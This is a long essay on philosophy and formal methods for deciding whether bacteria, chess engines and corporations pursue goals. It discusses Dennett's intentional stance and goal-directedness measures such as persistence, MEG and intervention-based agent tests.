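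In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who predict the Dow Jones index days ahead from the movements of particles, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. He thinks they would still be missing something. Suppose a broker orders shares by phone. The price would have moved in the same way if she had sent an email instead, or if a colleague had placed the order. The Martians could calculate each case separately, but they would have no reason to group the cases together. In each case somebody wanted the shares, and this is as much a fact about the market as the movements of the particles are.

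### Is successful prediction evidence or a definition?

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?* (forthcoming in *Synthese*), objects that Dennett's account makes agency depend too much on the observer. He keeps Dennett's method of explaining a system by treating it as an agent, but he takes the method's success as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. If people can explain a system well this way, and especially if they can't explain it well otherwise, it probably is an agent. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think gravity consists in being a good explanation.

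The difference matters when the evidence misleads. Dennett conceded that a startling discovery, such as that some "people" are puplets Martians control remotely, could upset our beliefs about who has a mind. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, replies that Dennett's definition gives him no reason to be upset, since the intentional stance would still predict the puppets' behaviour just as well. List's reading handles the case better because it can treat that behaviour as good evidence of agency while attributing the agency to the Martians.

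List takes the evidence to be evidence of intentional agency. In his account, an intentional agent represents how things are and how they should be, and acts on those representations. The bacterium meets at most the first condition. The activity of its protein CheA reflects whether the attractant concentration is rising, but nothing in the cell seems to represent the high concentration it is heading for. The chess engine Leela, whose neural network looks ahead, is a better candidate.

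The comparison with gravity is weaker for engines, because Stockfish's code accounts for every move it makes. List answers that systems have several levels of description. Physics accounts for everything a computer does, yet no software engineer could work without talking about programs. That is a good defence of describing Stockfish as an agent, but it doesn't show that the description is necessary, since someone who can run a second copy of the program can predict its moves without it.

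### What does a rock want?

If every system can count as pursuing a goal, we learn nothing about a system by saying that it does. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give deliberately silly examples. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that calls for 20 degrees whatever its sensor reads might have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

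The problem has a more exact form in machine learning, where researchers sometimes try to infer a system's goal by looking for a reward function that its behaviour maximises. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. A function that gives every outcome zero always fits, because every behaviour then produces the same total reward. Under that function, whatever the thermostat does is optimal, and so is the opposite behaviour.

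*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that we wouldn't exclude much by requiring a goal for which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same inputs has such a goal, which is to do exactly what it does, with a single departure making success permanently impossible.

Dennett's idea of a shorter description rules out both tricks. The zero reward function leaves all 30 chess moves open at each turn, so recording a game still takes 196 bits. The tailor-made goal has to include the complete list of moves, so it doesn't shorten the description either.

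The rock is harder to dismiss, because "it wants to get to the bottom" is shorter than a list of all the places it passes through. But a description based on gravity and friction is about as short and also gives the rock's speed. A description that uses a goal therefore has to be better than the best one that doesn't, as well as better than the full list. The broken thermostat fails this test too, because "its setting is stuck at 20" gives all the same predictions as the goal and also implies that turning the dial won't help.

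A working thermostat barely passes. Dennett was willing to attribute half a dozen beliefs and desires to it, but he noted that the same device could regulate the water in a tank if connected differently, so very little ties its states to temperature. He saw "no magic moment" between thermostats and people at which real representation begins. The computer scientist John McCarthy agreed in his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that the thermostat belongs at the bottom of the scale, and compared including it to including 1 or 2 in the number system. He also thought that words like "belief" make sense only within approximate theories, so we need not give them up in ordinary cases because odd cases have no clear answer.

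### A chess player made of stored moves

A chess program could in principle play without calculating, by looking up the best move in a table of every possible position. Shannon mentioned such a dictionary in 1950 but dismissed it as impractical, since it would need about 10⁴³ entries. The program would play perfectly. If its opponent made an unexpected move, or somebody removed one of its rooks, it would look up the new position and carry on, so it would pass any behavioural test for wanting to win.

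The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a similar machine, which held conversations from a stored list, to argue that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. He argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the conversation machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent. The same objection would be hard to make about the chess table, because its moves are faultless.

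The table does differ internally from Stockfish. Changing one sign in a program like Shannon's makes it play to lose in every position, whereas changing one entry in the table alters one move in one position. No part of the table corresponds to the goal of winning. Its moves all lead towards checkmate because whoever filled it in was looking for winning moves.

That may be a good reason to call the table unintelligent, but something can have a goal without being intelligent, as a torpedo does. The table's play tends towards checkmate and changes with the position to get there, so in the behavioural sense it pursues a win. It lacks the kind of internal representation List asks for, so he could say its play is misleading evidence, as the puppets' behaviour was.

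Good play over a wide range of chess positions is evidence about how a real engine works inside, because nobody could build a table that stores a move for every position. Complete tables exist only for endings with very few pieces. A program that plays well in positions nobody has stored must be working out its moves in some way that needs less storage. If storage were unlimited, good play wouldn't be evidence of this, since the program could look up every move.

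### Systems that make mistakes

Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the agent is rational, but real agents often aren't. In Stich's example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change. If the boy were perfectly rational, he would have to believe that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or want to cheat. Stich would first assume that the boy isn't good at sums yet. This ordinary explanation can't apply to an ideally rational agent, who would never get a sum wrong.

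Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work and calls them the hard line and the soft line. The hard line is that people leave the intentional stance when they predict mistakes. A player who says "He'll forget about your knight once you move your queen" is using a rough generalisation about how people work, which belongs to the design stance. Mistakes should also be fairly rare, because natural selection favours creatures with true beliefs.

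Stich argues that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which can be false. An animal that falls ill after eating one kind of berry and then avoids everything similar will wrongly treat most of what it avoids as harmful, but it will survive.

On the soft line, the observer starts with an ideal agent and then allows for particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Dennett had doubts about this, and compared a theory of belief that permits some level of error to a version of chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. Stich prefers the soft line to the hard one but would drop the ideal. He thinks we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves. That would explain why we are puzzled by somebody who sees a fire alarm flash, remembers his instructions and still does nothing, but not by somebody who makes an error in arithmetic.

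The evidence from chess and business also counts against assuming perfect rationality. We can predict the human players whose moves Maia predicts, and the small companies in the Texas electricity market, more accurately from their goal and a known weakness than from their goal alone.

Stich's own method works less well for bacteria, since nobody can imagine being one. He raises a similar problem for Dennett by asking whether a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly should believe that an insect is there, that food is there, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth. When a bacterium swims towards methyl-aspartate, assuming that it is rational doesn't tell us whether it wants food and has mistaken the chemical for it, or wants the chemical and has made no mistake.

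McCarthy suspected that we often need to attribute only part of a mind to a system, such as a belief without a goal. It seems about right to attribute a goal but no beliefs to the bacterium. We can say that it heads for higher concentrations of attractant, and test this, without deciding what it believes the attractant is.

### Where does the corporation end?

Abel and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame. They divide the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed into four, and argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each one. A company that makes water pumps can illustrate all four.

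The observer has to decide what belongs to the system. Suppose the company sells each pump for 100, spends 30 making it and pays a supplier another 60 for the motor, so it earns 10. The motor costs the supplier 50 to make, so the supplier also earns 10. The company then switches to another supplier who charges 58. Its own profit rises to 12, but the old supplier's falls to zero. If we draw the boundary around the company, the switch raised profit by 2 and looks like successful profit-seeking. If we include the old supplier, which may have worked for nobody else for twenty years, the switch lowered their joint profit from 20 to 12 and looks like a blunder.

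The observer also has to choose which causes to consider when deciding where an action came from. Suppose the company closes a plant after its bank refuses to renew a loan. If we consider only the refusal and the closure, the bank seems to have pushed the company into it. If we also consider that the directors voted to close the plant and could have sold the head office instead, the closure looks like the company's own act. Abel and colleagues argue that a system can count as an agent under one reasonable choice of variables but not under another.

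Any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A company's cost cutting, for example, usually serves both profit and survival. The two goals require different actions only in unusual situations, such as when the owners would make more by selling everything and closing the company. If the company has never been in such a situation, an observer who only wants the goal that fits its past behaviour has no basis for choosing between them.

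Finally, the observer decides which changes in behaviour count as **adaptation**. Suppose the company always matches its rival's price unless that would mean selling at a loss. When the rival cuts its price from 100 to 95, the company does the same. It has adapted if any change of price counts, but not if only a new pricing rule counts, because it followed the same rule throughout.

### Relative, as velocity is?

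Needing a frame of reference doesn't by itself make goal pursuit subjective. A passenger asleep on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to her seat, but people who use the same frame will agree on her velocity. Likewise, anyone who draws the boundary around the pump company alone has to agree that the switch raised profit by 2, and anyone who includes the old supplier has to agree that it lowered combined profit by 8.

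The comparison works well for the boundary and fairly well for the choice of causes, but less well for the other two parts. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one of the passenger's velocities into the other by subtraction, but no such calculation converts one standard of "meaningful goal" into another. Two people who agree on every fact about the company may still disagree about what should count as a goal, much as they might disagree about how tall a man has to be to count as tall. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a mathematical definition of a reference frame or a formal proof of their claim.

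Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. In physics, all steadily moving frames are equally good, but some ways of dividing up the world are worse than others for predicting what a company will do. For example, a boundary around its sales department and half of another company's warehouse would be useless. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help in choosing a frame, but they leave the question open.

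Goals also differ in how much they depend on our description of the system. Stockfish steers towards won positions under almost any sensible description. Leela's apparent goal can depend more on whether we consider its policy network alone or together with the search. A rock has a goal only if the standard for having one is so loose that everything meets it.

Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson disagreed about cases where two descriptions both work. Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's thoughts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought the accounts could differ more seriously than that. Suppose two analysts predict 100 yes-or-no decisions by a company, one assuming that it wants profit and the other that it wants survival. They are both right about 70 and both wrong about 10. They disagree about the other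 20, and each is right about half of those, for a total of 80. If there is no pattern in their failures, neither can improve. Dennett would say that both have found a real pattern and that no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

Dennett accepts that closer study might have predicted the 20 disputed decisions, but says the analysts would then have abandoned the intentional stance. That is true, but someone who wants to understand the company has no reason to keep to that stance. She can read the minutes and check how the company pays its managers. If their bonuses depend on profit and nobody has ever discussed the risk of bankruptcy, the first analyst has the better account of what guides the company's decisions. If the minutes and bonuses partly support both analysts' accounts, Dennett is probably right that there is nothing more to find.

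### Several interpretations at once

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's workings are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal, rather than whether the intentional stance predicts the system better than physics does. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent has to choose actions that earn rewards, with only incomplete evidence about the state of the world. An interpretation matches each internal state of the system to a belief, expressed as probabilities. It is consistent if the beliefs change with new evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, and if each action is the best one given the current belief and the goal.

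Suppose a robot has to reach into one of two boxes, one of which contains food. A sensor gives it five readings, each "left" or "right". The robot's counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 for each "left" and down by 1 for each "right". After the fifth reading, the robot reaches left if the counter is above 0 and right if the counter is below 0.

Suppose the robot believes that each reading is correct 80% of the time. Every "left" should multiply the odds that the food is on the left by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every "right" should divide them by 4. The odds are therefore 4ⁿ, where n is the robot's counter. After four "lefts" and one "right", n is 3, the odds are 64 to 1, and the robot should be about 98% sure that the food is on the left. It reaches left, so we can consistently say that it wants the food.

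Suppose instead that the robot believes each reading is wrong 80% of the time. A count of 3 then makes it 98% sure the food is on the right. It reaches left, so it must want the empty box. This interpretation is just as consistent as the first, and both predict the same action after any series of readings, so no behavioural test could tell them apart.

Biehl and Virgo stress that a consistent belief needn't be correct. Their test depends only on the system, so the sensor's actual accuracy doesn't matter. If the counter sometimes jumped back to 0 for no reason, the robot's supposed beliefs would change without evidence, and the test would rule out both interpretations. But an observer has to know the system's internal workings to apply the test, and the system has to update its beliefs exactly and act optimally to pass it. Few real systems do either, so Stich's complaint about ideal rationality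 applies even more strongly here.

McGregor and colleagues look only at a system's behaviour and consider every combination of beliefs and goals that would make that behaviour optimal. In one of their examples, an agent wants to succeed at least once. It has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step, but it can't tell whether it did. Action A would bring a second success if the first step worked, but only action B can bring a first success if it didn't. The agent should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing to it. An observer could explain everything the agent does by saying that it believes it failed, or by saying that it thinks it probably succeeded and chooses B in case it didn't.

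They regard this variety as a strength, because it reflects the choice an observer really has. But they admit that their framework can't yet be used to tell which interpretations are more natural or useful. It allows an observer to assign a system the pointless goal of doing exactly what it does anyway, so it still needs something like Dennett's preference for short descriptions.

McGregor and colleagues show that if partly random behaviour is optimal for some goal, at least one non-random behaviour is equally good. *E. coli* tumbles partly at random, so its behaviour is not the only optimal one for any goal of the kind they consider. Limited memory can change this, since an agent that can't remember where it has been may do best by choosing at random. This exception may well apply to a bacterium, which remembers only the last few seconds.

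Inverted *Salmonella* mutants, which swim away from attractants, present the same choice as the robot. We can say that a mutant wants to avoid the attractant and reads its receptors correctly, or that it wants the attractant and reads them backwards. Both accounts fit its movements, so any reason to prefer one must come from something else, such as the mutant's ancestry.

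## Can goal pursuit be measured across the three cases?

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure goal pursuit, but they have mostly tried them on simulated mice and small grids. To apply one to a bacterium or a company, somebody must first supply information such as what the goal might be or what else could explain the behaviour.

### Measuring the path

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned Nagel's two tests, recovery from disturbance and success from different starting points, into quantities that anyone can compute from a record of a system's movements. They call the first one persistence:

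P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to its goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. A system that always moves closer scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. R depends on the surroundings. On an open line, half of all random moves lead closer, so R is a half. A piece at the edge of a grid may have three possible moves, only one of which leads closer, so R is a third.

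Their other quantity, plasticity, compares the length of the path with the distance the system had to cover. They plot path length against starting distance for many runs, fit a straight line with slope S, and take

Q = 1/S

If every extra centimetre of distance adds one centimetre of path, plasticity is 1. If it adds two centimetres, plasticity is 0.5.

Lee and McShea applied both formulas to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a steady gradient of the attractant methyl-aspartate. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, so roughly 52% of the cells' half-second moves led up the gradient. The simplified cell that tumbles with probability 0.4 on the way up and 0.5 on the way down would score 0.11. Plasticity was 0.71 for cells that reached one finish line and 0.50 for a second line further up the gradient.

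Lee and McShea also tested a man who had to use one fingertip to find a heat source under a metal plate. His persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 over most distances, well above the bacterium's, but his plasticity was only about 0.18. They warn against ranking the man against the bacterium, because the tasks were so different. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two components, which can vary separately.

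The plasticity figures deserve some caution because they include only cells that reached the finish line while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea saw no reason to think the missing tracks distort the slope. But suppose some mutants can't tumble, so they swim in a straight line, half of them up the gradient and half down. Their persistence is 0. The ones that reach the finish line all take the shortest route, so their plasticity is a perfect 1, although none of them responds to the attractant.

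Neither formula can identify an agent. The ball in the valley scores 1 on both if nobody pushes it too hard, and Lee and McShea don't propose a score above which a system counts as goal-directed. They designed the measures for systems that people already agree pursue goals, and the observer has to know where the goal is. An inverted *Salmonella* mutant would score below zero if its goal is taken to be more attractant and above zero if its goal is taken to be less attractant.

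A chess engine moves through positions rather than space, but the formula for persistence still works in endings with very few pieces, where complete tables give the number of moves to a forced checkmate. A good move reduces this number. If 4 of 20 legal moves do so, R is 0.2, and an engine that plays one of them 90% of the time has a persistence of (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.88. In the middle of a game, nobody can count the good moves because nobody knows how many moves away checkmate is.

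For a company, one could count the quarters in which profit rose. But R would then be the chance that profit would have risen under managers who weren't trying to raise it. That chance might be high in a boom and close to zero in a recession, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate it.

### The probability that a system is an agent

Lee and McShea's measures start from the assumption that there is a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate how likely it is that a system has one. They compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. An observer who describes a system as a device states how it responds to its inputs, while one who describes it as an agent states what it is trying to achieve. If the observer considers both equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

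probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D)

A is the average probability of the observed actions under the agent descriptions, with each description weighted by how plausible it was at the start. D is the same average for the device descriptions.

Suppose a toy car on a track takes ten steps, each either left or right, and all ten lead towards a lamp. If the car moves at random, the probability of this is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. If it is an agent that steps towards the lamp 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. But the observer didn't know in advance that the lamp was the target. If there were 20 equally likely targets, the agent's probability has to be multiplied by 1/20, which reduces it to about 0.017. The odds are still about 18 to 1 in favour of the agent. After five steps, they would have slightly favoured random movement.

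If the lamp is on the left, all ten steps were also "left", and the observer must also consider the fixed rule "always go left". This rule predicts every step with certainty, so with the same weight of 1/20 it gives the ten steps a probability of 0.05. That is almost three times the agent's 0.017, so the fixed rule is now the better description.

Moving the lamp to the other end of the track could provide evidence for the agent description, whereas more steps to the left won't. If the car then turns round, the fixed rule is ruled out, because it assigned zero probability to a step to the right. If the car keeps going left, each step makes the agent description ten times less likely relative to the rule.

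Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. In this test, an agent headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes, while a device chose each step based only on the previous step and the square in front. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the method classed it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method put the odds that it was an agent at more than 900 to 1.

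In another run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough. The odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, far higher than for the perfect run to the magenta balloon. The long route included mistakes, but also many more steps that were hard to explain with the devices. The probability therefore measures the evidence for a goal, and a clumsy agent can provide more of it than a skilful one if its task is harder.

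The result also depends on which descriptions the observer allows. One triangle headed for a balloon and then switched to another balloon. It looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed descriptions of agents that switch goals. They accept this dependence and call the probability subjective, since it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds. Chess would be much harder, because calculating A requires the best action for every possible goal, and nobody knows the best move in most chess positions. Orseau and colleagues also discuss informally the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. The same argument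 applies equally to Leela's policy network. But the short description helps an observer predict moves only if the observer can work out good moves.

The method would probably class the bacterium as a device. The best rule for climbing a gradient is to keep running while the concentration rises and to tumble as soon as it falls. The simplified cell follows this rule 60% of the time when the concentration rises and 50% when it falls. A device description with one number for each situation fits this behavior exactly. An agent description with a single error rate fits slightly worse, and the difference would add up over thousands of runs. The cell would still reach the attractant, but its response is so simple that describing the attractant as a goal doesn't shorten the description.

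### Scoring a mouse that wants cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming a particular goal than by guessing. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, develops Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if it helps with prediction. In slightly simplified notation, the score of a policy π for a given utility function is

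MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and π is the policy the system actually follows. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each decision, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The policies π′ are models of how something with that goal might behave. For every possible level of success, there is a model that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The observer uses whichever model predicts best, so even an incompetent agent can get a score.

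In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares, smells which one contains cheese, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its average score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing scores log ½, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that chooses at random has an MEG of 0.

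A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts the mouse's movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign in front of the score when a system does worse than chance.

An observer who doesn't know the goal can use the formula to search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a simulated walk along a cliff in a strong wind. They made the task easier in stages by widening the target from one square to four. The best policy's score for the goal of reaching the target fell, because more policies would have reached it by accident. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest squares of the target, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behavior well. Making some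 profit is likewise an easy target for a company in a good year, so a company that reaches it has given little evidence of trying.

Existing data allow rough estimates for two of the three cases. If we treat each half-second move of the bacteria in Lee and McShea's channel as a choice between up and down, with 52% going up, each move scores about 0.0008. Scores add up over decisions, so ten minutes of swimming would score about 1, more than the perfect mouse gets for its single decision. This estimate is crude because a bacterium controls only how soon it tumbles.

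In chess, a forecaster who gives 30 legal moves equal probability scores log(1/30), or −3.4. The small searchless network chose the same move as Stockfish about 63% of the time. A forecaster who gives Stockfish's move a probability of 63% and divides the rest equally among the other 29 scores −1.9 on average, an improvement of 1.5 per move out of a possible 3.4. This shows roughly how much assuming that the network is trying to win helps to predict its moves. A proper calculation would need the winning chances after every legal move.

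Researchers can't calculate a company's score, because building the model policies requires knowing what would have happened if the company had acted differently. MacDermott and colleagues admit that records of past behaviour aren't enough for that. A researcher can put a simulated mouse back in its grid repeatedly to see what else it would do, but she can't make a company repeat last year with different prices.

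The choice of variables also affects the score. To exclude the trivial goal of doing whatever the system already does, MacDermott and colleagues recommend defining goals in terms of outcomes, not the system's own actions. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system actually pursues, the system's score may be far too low. They therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence and don't take a low score as proof that the system has no goal.

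### No cheese, several cheeses and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments use the example of a mouse and some cheese. In one, they remove the cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for it from one that is wandering about.

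MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour in a grid without cheese is equally directed at cheese. This seems true of the formula but a weak objection to it. If the score measures evidence, watching a mouse in a grid without cheese should provide no evidence about whether it is pursuing cheese, and an observer who wants to know more can add some. The objection is more serious for goals that nobody can supply. An alchemist who spends his life looking for the philosopher's stone would score zero for that goal however hard he worked.

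Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want the cheese now or be happy to get it tomorrow. Rajcic and Søgaard make the same point about a tennis player, who may want to win or to win by a certain margin. New situations can separate some of these goals. For example, "reach a won position" and "checkmate the opponent" look the same for most of a chess game, but the searchless network plays aimlessly in won positions, so the first describes it better. Every such test leaves finer distinctions unresolved, though, and the cliff walk shows that the formula tends to favour a narrow goal even when the system was built for a broader one.

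A different problem arises when two mice compete for one piece of cheese and each can see what the other does. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's policy, so the observer can't work out what a cheese-seeking mouse would do without first knowing its rival's policy. Rajcic and Søgaard report that the work needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

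This affects the three cases to different degrees. A bacterium's neighbours mostly don't matter in a laboratory channel. An engine always has an opponent, but an observer can choose one with a fixed policy, such as an old version of Stockfish, and treat it as part of the environment. A company in the Texas electricity market has to guess its rivals' bids while they guess its bids, and they may all change their methods before the calculation is finished.

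Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. But people who agree on the goal, the available actions and the model will all calculate 0.19 for MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. Those choices aren't arbitrary either, since only some goals still predict the mouse's behavior well when the cheese moves. The objections do rule out a single measure of how goal-directed a system is in general.

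### Unwilling or unable?

A mouse that fails to reach the cheese may not want it, or may be unable to smell it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separate willingness from capability. They divide a system's improvement over random performance by the improvement it could have made if it had fully used its abilities, which they estimate by testing each ability separately. Most of the language models they tested in spring 2025 measured blocks carefully when that was their only task, but took fewer measurements when they also had to build a tower with the blocks, and so scored below 1.

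The profit figures from the Texas market are also ratios of actual to possible improvement, measured from what a company would make if it sold nothing beyond its contracts. But the possible profit is what an ideal bidder would have made, not what the company's own traders could have managed. When a small company makes 10% of it, we can't tell whether its managers don't care about the money or don't know how to bid. To find out, we would have to test the traders on bidding alone.

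Errors can also follow a pattern. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate mazes to an exit, and they put a key that didn't open anything in some of the mazes. The model picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards the key. Someone measuring only how well the model headed for the exit would have counted those moves as random mistakes.

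Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the numbers the model computes while working on a maze. The probes could roughly recover where the model placed itself and the exit, and which moves it was about to make. Jenner and colleagues also found information about upcoming moves in the numbers Leela computes while working on chess puzzles. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside helps. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to another program, which could only guess which task each network had learned. But the same task can produce very different weights, so weights are probably a poor place to look, and the other two teams did not rely on them.

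### Changing what actions do

A fixed rule fitted the toy car's ten steps to the left better than a goal did until somebody moved the lamp. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of intervention to define agents as systems that would switch to another policy "if their actions influenced the world in a different way". A company that sets its price to make a profit would choose another price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

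Their own example is a mouse on ice. The mouse can step left or right, but it slips and ends up on the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse steps left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice should step left. A mouse that keeps stepping right was following a habit.

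The test can also show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If someone arranges for the cheese to arrive regardless of where the mouse stands, a cheese-seeking mouse will stop adapting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues criticise Orseau and colleagues' approach because it considers only what a system actually does, which could make the rock in the pipe look like an agent. Their own method requires experiments that change the world in ways the system can find out about. The proof that this method identifies agents correctly also assumes that agents always respond in the best possible way, which few bacteria or companies do.

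The verdicts on the three cases below are inferences from the definition, not results that Kenton and colleagues report. In chess, a player who has no legal move but isn't in check is stalemated, and the game is a draw. Suppose the rules change so that the stalemated player loses. If somebody enters the new rule into Stockfish, its search will find stalemates and steer towards them in the next game. Its evaluation function will still reflect the old rules, so it won't value positions correctly when the stalemate is too far away for the search to reach. Even so, its policy has changed because its moves now have different results.

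The searchless network has no way to take in the new rule, so it would still rate a stalemating move as a draw and fail the test. But if its makers had Stockfish rescore the positions under the new rule and repeated the training, the new network would seek stalemates. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about a thermostat. An existing thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. The researchers accept that the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, and think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

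Stockfish's pass is questionable because someone had to enter the new rule into the engine. If only the arbiter's computer has the rule, Stockfish will play as before and can lose a hundred games to stalemate without learning from them. A human player would ask for an explanation after the first loss. Whether Stockfish is an agent by this test therefore depends on whether entering a rule counts as giving the engine information or as rebuilding it.

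For a bacterium, the equivalent of worse ice would be a reversed motor, so that the signal to tumble makes the cell run and vice versa. A cell that could adapt its policy would reverse its signals. But nothing in the chemotaxis circuit could detect the need to, because the methyl tags don't record whether running has been leading the cell to more attractant. The single cell would keep swimming the wrong way and fail the test.

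If a mutation also reversed the signals in one of the cell's descendants, that descendant could climb gradients again and, where food is unevenly distributed, would tend to leave more offspring. After enough generations, most of the population might have the new policy. By Kenton and colleagues' reasoning, the lineage together with natural selection passes the test that the cell fails, which is odd for anyone who thinks the swimming cell has the goal.

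A company's staff can notice when its actions stop having the same effects, for example when customers become less sensitive to price. Among the American retail chains, price differences between chains fitted profit-seeking better than price differences between one chain's shops. This suggests that a chain would probably adapt to a change in its customers as a whole but not to a change in one town. The evidence is indirect, because the study compared different chains and did not test how a chain responds when its customers change.

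The test might also help to separate a company's goals from its members' goals. Suppose the managers' bonuses depend on profit, and the owners announce that everyone will now get the same bonus regardless of profit. If the managers stop adjusting prices when costs change, profit was only a means to their pay, as the mouse's position was only a means to cheese. If the board then notices the falling profit and replaces them, the company as a whole passes the test for profit even though the managers fail it.

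The table separates measured results from rough estimates and from arguments without data.

| Measure | Bacterium | Chess engine | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence and plasticity | Measured: persistence about 0.04, plasticity 0.50 to 0.71 | Argued: possible in endings where the distance to checkmate is known | Argued: no obvious way to estimate what chance alone would achieve |
| Probability of being an agent | Argued: probably a device, because a two-number rule fits its tumbling | Argued: probably an agent, for an observer who can work out good moves | No data, and no agreed list of possible goals and rules to compare |
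| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Rough estimate from swimming data: 0.0008 per half-second | Rough estimate from matching moves: 1.5 per move out of 3.4 | Argued: out of reach, because nobody can rerun the company's decisions |
| Adapting when actions have different effects | Argued: the cell fails, its lineage passes | Argued: an engine with search passes if someone enters the new rules; the searchless network fails unless retrained | Argued, with indirect data from retail prices: passes for the chain as a whole, less clearly for each shop |

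## Which questions does the label "agent" help to answer?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. In the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's version of a well-known story, a priest asks the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than, say, petrol stations.

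A contrastive explanation is an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton held that it has to cite a difference, meaning a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative. Banks hold much more money than petrol stations, so money explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than petrol stations. It doesn't explain why he robbed rather than doing honest work, which was the priest's question, because honest work also pays.

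Likewise, calling a system an agent helps explain why it did one thing rather than another only if its goal favoured what it did.

### One event, several alternatives

Suppose Stockfish gives up a rook when it could have given up a pawn. Losing the rook lets it force checkmate in four moves, while losing the pawn would have left the game about even. "It is playing to win" explains why it gave up the rook rather than the pawn, even to a spectator who has never seen the code.

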